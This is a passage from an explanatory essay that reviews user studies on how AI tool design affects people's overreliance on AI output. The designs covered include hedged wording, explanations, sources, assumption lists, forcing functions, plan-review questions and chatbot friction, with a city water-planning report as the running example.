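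Views on ownership were mixed. Two participants felt they were curating the system's ideas rather than creating their own, two felt its menus gave them more control than they had with ChatGPT, and two felt the images weren't theirs with either tool. Five said ChatGPT was still useful when they already had a clear picture of what they wanted.

Some of the benefit may not require a special tool. After using HAICo, a few people asked ChatGPT for ideas before asking it for an image. A chatbot could also offer several drafts. Wen and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people who explored several alternatives before committing to one produced better and more varied designs. It would be obvious to the water team that the axes were a choice if the chatbot offered three small grids with different axes, but not if it offered three sets of stories built on the same grid. Drafts with different titles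 can easily share most of their assumptions, as the two scenarios in Borås did.

### Do questions about goals help or hurt?

Kim and Mei propose asking about goals first, but in the clarifying-question experiment, questions beforehand led to less review afterwards. A tool that starts with questions might therefore worsen the problem it is supposed to fix.

But Zheng and colleagues gave people two ready-made options, each with a benefit and a drawback. Someone choosing between fitting a smart lock herself and having it fitted doesn't need to think about what else the lock has to do. An open question about what the water scenarios are for, by contrast, requires a planner to come up with her own answer, which she can later check the report against.

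Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested something close to open goal-setting. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group began with a tutor-like chatbot and could switch to one that would write text for them only after they had written a position and at least one argument for it. A fourth group also began with the tutor, but each person got access to the writing chatbot at a time copied from someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written.

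| | Ordinary chatbot | Write a position first | Wait for a set time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |

People who first had to write a position sent more prompts than either of the other groups. Both they and the people who only waited copied much less text than people with the ordinary chatbot, so the drop in copying may have come from the delay or the tutor rather than from stating a position.

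The waiting group is an imperfect comparison. Su and colleagues recruited its members later instead of assigning them at random, and 34 of the 94 never got the writing chatbot before they submitted their essays, 14 of them because of a software fault. Of the 98 people who unlocked the chatbot by writing a position, only 46 used it.

Afterwards, everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources without AI help. Half the passages were flawed. People who had written a position first worked faster than the other two AI groups. They spotted flawed passages about as accurately as the waiting group and were better at identifying the type of error. Their speed may reflect a better grasp of the sources rather than less careful checking. But the passages did not answer the participants' own requests, so a sense that the AI had understood them could not have made participants less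 careful.

The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows whether open questions about goals make people check the resulting answer more or less. A direct test could give everyone the same water report. One group would answer no questions beforehand, and another would choose between pairs of options. A third would write a few sentences about what the scenarios were for and what could upset the city's plans. A fourth would write about the same topics, but on a page the model never received. For the second and third groups, the report would open by restating their answers.

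The report would break two requirements, the first on a topic the questions covered and the second on a topic they didn't, and would omit an uncertainty that experts agreed was important. If feeling understood makes people relax, those who wrote to the model should miss the first broken requirement more often than those who wrote privately. If having their own standard helps people, both writing groups should notice the missing uncertainty more often than those who chose between options.

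Both could be true. If so, a tool should ask open questions but avoid reassuring people that it has taken their answers into account.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A tool can also deliver everything at once and show how confident it is. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI system that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its answers without such phrases (75% vs. 81%) and got more questions right (73% vs. 64%).

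People without AI got 74% right, so the hedges did little more than offset the errors a bad assistant caused. With a good assistant, the same caution could lead people to reject correct answers.

The experimenters chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. The improvement probably came from participants being more careful in general. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. Hedges might help considerably more if they appeared mostly on wrong answers.

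Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had smaller effects on agreement and accuracy than first-person wording, and neither effect was statistically significant. However, people who saw the first-person version were less willing to use the system in future (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges), while those who saw the impersonal version were not. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a commercial reason to choose the impersonal wording, even though it helps less.

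Near-synonyms can also have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and on those beginning "I'm pretty confident it's" 84%. For "I'm not sure, maybe it's", the figure was 4%. That phrase would prevent overreliance, but someone who discards an answer hasn't questioned it either. The water team needs wording that sends it back to the choice of axes, which a general expression of doubt wouldn't do.

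*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared more and less precise ways of marking uncertainty in AI answers. In the study, 192 people got medical questions with the same AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw doubtful words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no marking.

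The red shading raised agreement with the AI to 73%, from 67% without marking. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it opened the linked sources for 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. None of the markings made people more accurate.

The diagram may have made the answer look finished, since a reader who sees every step already weighed may feel that the checking is done. One participant reported not verifying answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest instead that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without leaving the page. Accuracy was nearly the same with the diagram (65%) as without any marking (66%), so the missing searches did no obvious harm.

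People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no marking, so overconfidence doesn't explain the drop in searching. It's also unclear whether the level of detail caused the drop, because the diagram, bar and red shading differ in many other ways. The scores came from the model, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

### Explanations, sources and lists of assumptions

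Many AI answers come with an explanation and links to sources, both of which should make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how these additions affect people's wish to ask more. In their experiment, 308 people answered questions such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. People could then write a follow-up question or say that they were satisfied.

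| | Wrote a follow-up (correct answer) | Wrote a follow-up (wrong answer) | Adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 71% | 65% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 28% | 28% | 83% |
| With sources | 34% | 47% | 68% |
| With both | 13% | 26% | 77% |

Part of the drop in follow-up questions is harmless, because a bare "yes" makes people want to know why and an explanation already answers that. But explanations reduced follow-up questions about wrong answers almost as much as about right ones, and made people slightly more likely to adopt the wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, sources reduced follow-up questions less than explanations did, and made people less likely to adopt it. The exact rates may not carry over to ordinary conversations, because the participants knew much less about these topics than a planner would know about her own city, and the researchers never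 showed them a reply to their questions.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source. On average, participants clicked on at least one link about a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, but the people who clicked may simply have been more careful.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still adopted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

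Links would help the water team check its rainfall figures, but they wouldn't reveal the missing uncertainty, because every source in the report could be accurate and relevant. A list of assumptions and open questions would suit that problem better. The report might begin with a note that the model selected climate drying and population growth as the axes, that it considered customers' willingness to pay but left it out, and that nobody has checked whether two axes are enough.

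*Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that AI tools produce rough drafts with comments that point out uncertainties and alternatives. A draft could be a bulleted outline of the whole or a single finished paragraph that shows the intended depth and tone. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing which requirements a tool has checked and which conclusions still depend on assumptions. They warn against just marking a topic as "covered", because people could then feel that it needs no more attention. They also suggest that the tool run extra checks on the parts of an answer it has asked the user about, since people are most likely to miss errors there.

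None of these studies tested such a list. The results for the diagram are a reason for caution, because a tidy list of five assumptions may look complete. The team might debate all five and never think of a sixth. Experimenters could test this by leaving the most serious weakness off the list and checking whether readers find it less often than readers who get no list. A blank space at the end for readers' own additions might help, and the same experiment could test that.

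### What developers ask of their models

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do and how confident it is. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, similarly asks models to be open about their confidence and actions, and to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. The constitution also accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but that changes if she has said she wants to improve.

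Under either document, "Your report is ready" would be a poor way to deliver the water scenarios if the model had not checked its figures. A better message would be "I drafted four scenarios from two uncertainties I chose, and I have not verified the rainfall data."

These statements describe what the companies want. They don't show how often the models comply, or whether users think more when the models do. The hedging experiments suggest that the effect on users depends heavily on the wording. A model could report its uncertainty honestly and still make people more inclined to agree with it, as the red shading did.

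### Does unfinished output waste capable users' time?

An experienced planner who has already chosen her two uncertainties may just want the four stories quickly. Questions about her goals and a list of forces to rank would only slow her down. The five HAICo participants who still saw a use for ChatGPT rightly made a similar point.

This objection applies most strongly to text that is deliberately hard to use. In *Ai.llude*, writers had to rework the rough suggestions whether or not they had anything to gain from it. An outline is also unfinished, but it can be clear, and it takes less time to read than the report it replaces.

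The stopping rule gives a rough idea of when an extra stage is worth adding. If looking over a list of uncertainties takes ten minutes, and the other figures for the water report stay the same, the stage is worth adding when the chance of a serious flaw is above about 1.4%. The chance is surely higher than that for a team that has never discussed its axes, but it may well be lower for the experienced planner, who has already argued about hers with colleagues.

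So far, studies have measured little added time. In the essay experiment, people who had to write a position first reported more effort than people with the ordinary chatbot, but the total time spent on the two tasks did not differ significantly between the groups. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) reports an experiment in which 75 people wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of a model. Those whose version was trained to help them discover what they wanted were more satisfied and spent less time. But these people started without a clear aim, so the result is weak evidence about users who already have one. Higher satisfaction also isn't evidence of closer checking, since the people who answered clarifying questions were more satisfied too.

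Some capable users want to be slowed down. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, 16 experienced AI users at a technology company wrote instructions for a project lasting several months, once for a colleague and once for an AI. The instructions for the AI were about twice as long, and many included points where it should stop and check in. One researcher planning a literature review wanted to approve the search criteria before the AI began searching. Several participants hoped the pauses would help them keep up with the AI's work. They might not have wanted the same pauses for a report that takes a minute to generate, though.

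If people can skip a stage, a rushed team will skip it. Kim and Mei object to remedies that depend on self-control because the people who most need help, such as adolescents and writers with ADHD, often find self-control hardest. Su and colleagues' rule avoids this problem by letting people through once they have done the work, so a planner who arrives with two uncertainties and a reason for choosing them would go straight to the stories. A fixed delay applies whether or not people have done the work. In the waiting group, 12 people had submitted their essays before the writing chatbot was due to become available, while 16 others got it when they hadn't written a word.

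But the software checked only that an essay contained a position and a supporting argument, not that the writer had thought about either. The water team could have passed a similar check by typing that climate drying and population growth matter most because they affect supply and demand, and they would have received the same report.

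## Do pauses, questions and reflection prompts help, and what do they cost?

A tool can also interrupt the reader without changing the output. The water team would still get its 3,000-word report, but someone would have to answer a question about its assumptions before downloading it. In some experiments, interruptions like this have made people follow bad AI advice less often. They also take time and annoy people, who can sometimes click through them without thinking.

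### Making people decide first, click or wait

In software, a cognitive forcing function is a step that makes the user think before accepting an output. The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes a doctor stop and consider other explanations for a patient's symptoms.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

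When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who faced a forcing function followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw it immediately. In these cases, people who faced a forcing function found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for those with no AI. Across all the meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%), so they seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain.

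People rated the versions with forcing functions as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. The people who liked and trusted the tool most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This is true of the hardest measure, choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement. But people low in the trait gained nearly as much as people high in it when they only had to find the right ingredient.

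The 30-second wait did about as well as the other two designs, but a pause can make an answer look better than it is. NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* reports that people rated similar answers as more thoughtful and useful after a longer delay than after two seconds. Many assumed the system was thinking during the pause. A planner who waits a minute for her scenarios may therefore trust them more, unless she has something to work out while she waits.

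### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show users a list of planned steps before the finished work. Users can catch a misunderstanding in the plan without reading the whole draft, but they can also approve the plan without checking it closely because it sounds sensible.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people each review five AI plans and the resulting drafts. The tasks included summarising a news article and analysing reviews of a productivity app. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or some irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft.

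People read the plan and the draft and rated how ready the work was to use. The 60 people in the control group then just clicked "Proceed". The 45 in the Assumptions group picked a step and said what the AI had assumed there, choosing from a few options or writing their own answer. The 50 in the What-if group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. The other 59 answered both questions, starting with Assumptions. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

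Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as overreliance when it accepted a flawed plan or draft. The What-if group did this most often and the Assumptions group least often. The effect size (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.19, which for groups of these sizes means a gap of at most about 19 percentage points.

That was the only significant difference in overreliance. The Assumptions group did not differ detectably from the control group, who just clicked "Proceed", so the experiment gives a reason to prefer one question to the other but much less reason to think that either is better than no question. The Assumptions group did change their ratings more often than the control group (V = 0.12), but changing a rating doesn't necessarily mean finding the error, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between people.

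The main result is harder to trust because a second analysis in an appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the order of the groups. In that analysis, the Assumptions group is the least accurate (33%) and the What-if group the most accurate (58%), with the control group at 52%. The researchers most likely scored mistakes as correct answers there by accident, because people also appear better at judging flawed work than sound work, the opposite of the raw results. If so, the adjusted results favour the Assumptions question, and one of two tests puts it ahead of the control. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and don't explain the reversal.

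If the Assumptions question really did work better, one reason may be that it is easier to answer. Ghosh and colleagues point out that each step of a plan already contains assumptions, so a reader only has to spot them. To answer a What-if question properly, the reader has to imagine a change and work out how it would affect the rest of the plan.

The two questions also differed in how much help they gave. A language model wrote the Assumptions options separately for each step, while the What-if questions came from a template. A good Assumptions option may have pointed people towards the flaw. The What-if question may have pointed them away from some errors, because nobody would choose a missing or irrelevant step as the most critical one in a plan. Choosing from a list takes little effort, which could explain why overall workload did not differ detectably among the four groups.

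Asking both questions did not reduce overreliance further. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that two rounds of reflection divided people's attention too much, and people rated the pair as more mentally demanding than the Assumptions question alone. They also answered the What-if question last, so the supposedly critical step may have been freshest in their minds when they wrote their feedback. But the group that answered both questions did not differ detectably from any other group in overreliance, so the experiment doesn't show that combining them is harmful.

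According to the paper's summary, users found the What-if question more helpful than the Assumptions question, but the difference was not statistically significant. Users clearly preferred the combination, which required the most effort, and that effort may be part of the reason. Someone who has worked out what would happen if a step failed has done some real thinking and has something to write in the feedback box, even if it is unrelated to the planted error.

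Another 12 people thought aloud while they worked and tried every version except the combination. Their preferences leaned in the opposite direction, with six preferring the Assumptions question and four preferring What-if.

Of the 12 people in these sessions, four read the AI's plan before its draft, five read mainly the draft, and three used the plan only to look things up. Seven turned to the source material only after the plan and draft had appeared, so they first saw the material through the AI's version of it.

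Both questions prompted people to go back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The Assumptions question led them to a step of the plan where the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source. Much of the benefit may come from rereading the source. If so, a tool could provide some of that benefit by opening the source beside the draft.

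The same question would suit the water report, as long as the planners wrote their own answers. Options written by a model could leave out the most important assumption, just as a ready-made list of assumptions could.

### Friction in every exchange

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of design friction, meaning deliberate effort or delay added to every exchange with a chatbot. Twenty-four people each wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words to questions such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They wrote one alone, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with each kind of friction. They then did 50 arithmetic problems to clear their short-term memory and tried to reproduce what they had written.

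| | What people had to do | Workload compared with ChatGPT | Ownership (out of 5) | Minutes | Recall (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ask and receive a normal reply | – | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.38 |
| No AI | Write alone | +3.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.88 |
| Elenchus | Work from the chatbot's questions, as it gave no answers | +5.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 0.78 |
| Less is More | Work with replies of one sentence | +4.6 | 3.4 | 5.2–5.4 | 0.59 |
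| User Echo | Write a tentative answer before the chatbot replied | +2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2–5.4 | 0.45 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | +5.7 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0.61 |
| Timer Lockout | Move a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +5.7 | 3.2 | 5.2–5.4 | 0.67 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | +4.6 | 3.0 | 5.2–5.4 | 0.61 |

On average, writing a short answer with a chatbot took longer under all six kinds of friction than writing one without it, and people remembered less of the answer and felt less ownership of it. Five of the six also took more effort.

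But these questions needed no research, and Chen and Gero did not measure how good the answers were. Writing alone added little more than a minute to a paragraph, but it could add weeks to a report on a city's water.

For people who will use a chatbot anyway, Elenchus is arguably the most worth the extra time and effort. It took about three minutes longer than ChatGPT and doubled recall. Less is More was somewhat quicker and easier than Elenchus but improved recall less. Only these two kinds of friction clearly helped people pick out their own sentence from four. With Less is More, people often built up an answer piece by piece. One person asked for a thesis statement, then a first claim, an explanation of it, evidence and examples.

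User Echo added the least work but did not clearly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people contributed an idea at the start and could then adopt the chatbot's complete answer without reading it closely. Other remedies that ask people for their view first could fail the same way. For example, the water team could write down two uncertainties of its own and then accept everything the model built on them.

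Think Multiplier was the slowest design and took the most work, yet other designs improved recall as much or more. One participant said supplying 100 words to get back 50 was "not a good trade-off". Another padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and a third pasted in text the model had written earlier. Timer Lockout improved recall more than Less is More did, but it was among the most frustrating designs. One person said the sudden loss of the text preoccupied them, leaving less attention for the argument.

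How useful a design was also depended on what people wanted at that moment. One participant had already settled on an argument and needed facts to support it, so the questions from Elenchus got in the way.

None of this shows that friction makes people question what a chatbot tells them. The experiment contained no planted errors, and people remember more of a text when they have written more of it themselves.

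### Breaking a decision into parts

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that breaks a model's reasoning into parts the user can inspect. It works through the purpose of the decision, the questions at issue, the assumptions and the different points of view before comparing options. The user can correct each part before the model writes the next, so this is also a form of staged delivery. For many claims, the system searches an uploaded report for passages that support or contradict them. Nine coloured icons show how each part rates on standards such as clarity and fairness.

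Thirteen people each made two decisions based on documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who did not know which tool each person had used judged the reasons given for the Criticality decisions to be better, and participants often preferred Criticality.

With 13 people using both tools, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 0.85 standard deviations of the gap between each person's two scores. Small experiments that find a difference also tend to exaggerate it. The two tools differed in many ways, so the result might be due to the evidence links, the editing, or the summary that Criticality writes at the end. If people borrowed from that summary, the raters were partly judging the model's work.

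Some features could also discourage questioning. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a student sees a red icon beside his goal, clicks "auto-fix", approves the new wording and watches the icon turn green. A language model produces the rating, and a row of green icons is itself a cue that the work is finished.

Criticality also switches off assumptions that have too little support in the uploaded report, and leaves them out of later steps unless the user switches them back on. If the water team uploaded studies of rainfall and population, nothing in them would support the assumption that customers would pay for a desalination plant. Criticality would fade that assumption and switch it off, although it is one of the things the team most needs to discuss.

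### Habituation, rejection and wasted effort

People may stop noticing a prompt that keeps appearing. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) compares reflection prompts to computer warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically. The participant who padded prompts with repeated letters found a way around the friction within a session of about an hour.

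de Jong also worries that professionals could come to rely on the prompts and reflect only when a tool tells them to. There is a hint of this in *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (2025), which describes a graduate robotics course where some students used ChatGPT through an interface that guided them towards good prompts. The good habits did not last once the interface was gone. The students had used it in only two sessions, though, so they may simply have needed more practice.

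Users may also reject the tool. About 75% of the students who used the guided interface saw no added value over the normal one. Chang and colleagues showed early designs to five professionals. Four wanted concrete recommendations, one wanted questions, and none wanted provocations, which they found confrontational and vague.

A prompt can work even if people dislike it, as the experiment with meals showed. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people estimating house prices over-relied on AI less often when it looked for flaws in their reasoning, although this took more mental effort. But people who dislike a tool can switch to another. De Jong points out that companies that reward speed will find it hard to justify the slower tool when a rival offers the same AI without the friction.

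Making the prompts optional would reduce the annoyance, but a planner in a hurry would probably leave them off. If they were compulsory, she would see the question but might still not think about it.

She may also lack the knowledge to answer the prompt. According to de Jong, people in an earlier experiment engaged with forcing functions when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Unlike a failed check on a piece of code, a prompt that follows every output gives her no new reason to suspect this one.

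When the output is sound, the effort can be wasted. A tester of *Critical Inker* (2026), a prototype that questions writers about their arguments, might get a question that the draft already seemed to answer. Suppose a prompt takes three minutes and raises the chance of finding a serious flaw by ten percentage points. Under the stopping rule, the prompt is worth using on the water report, where a missed flaw creates 40 hours of rework, if the chance of a flaw is above 1.25%. It is not worth using on an email where a mistake would take ten minutes to fix, because it would save at most one minute on average.

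An obvious solution is to interrupt people only when the stakes or uncertainty are high. Designers can also adjust the amount of friction. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* describes a writing task in which a tool highlighted possible errors and omissions for employees of the consultancy Accenture. A medium level of friction made them examine the text more closely without slowing them down much.

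The software still has to detect when a prompt is worth showing. High stakes are fairly easy to identify, because a user can say that a report will guide a large investment. Uncertainty is harder, because a model's output may give no sign of uncertainty about a scenario that its analysis left out.

Another option is to intervene only when users seem to need it. *Making Reasoning Visible* (2026) proposes this for students, using their recent errors and changes of strategy to decide when to offer help. The system would not interrupt students who are reasoning steadily, which should prevent "hint fatigue", and teachers could override it. A similar tool for planners might step in when someone tries to circulate a long report a minute after it appears, though it would sometimes interrupt an expert who needed only a minute. de Jong adds that any such system has to judge its users' competence, which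 takes some control away from professionals.

We don't know whether selective prompts would keep working for weeks. The experiment with meals took about 15 minutes, and the ones on AI plans and chatbot friction took about an hour. de Jong wrote in September 2026 that researchers had mostly evaluated reflection prompts in single sessions. The longer studies de Jong describes looked at topics such as chess players' use of AI feedback and logistics experts' trust in a planning system, but did not test whether people kept their ability to reason without AI. Showing prompts less often should give people less practice at dismissing them, but this is a guess.
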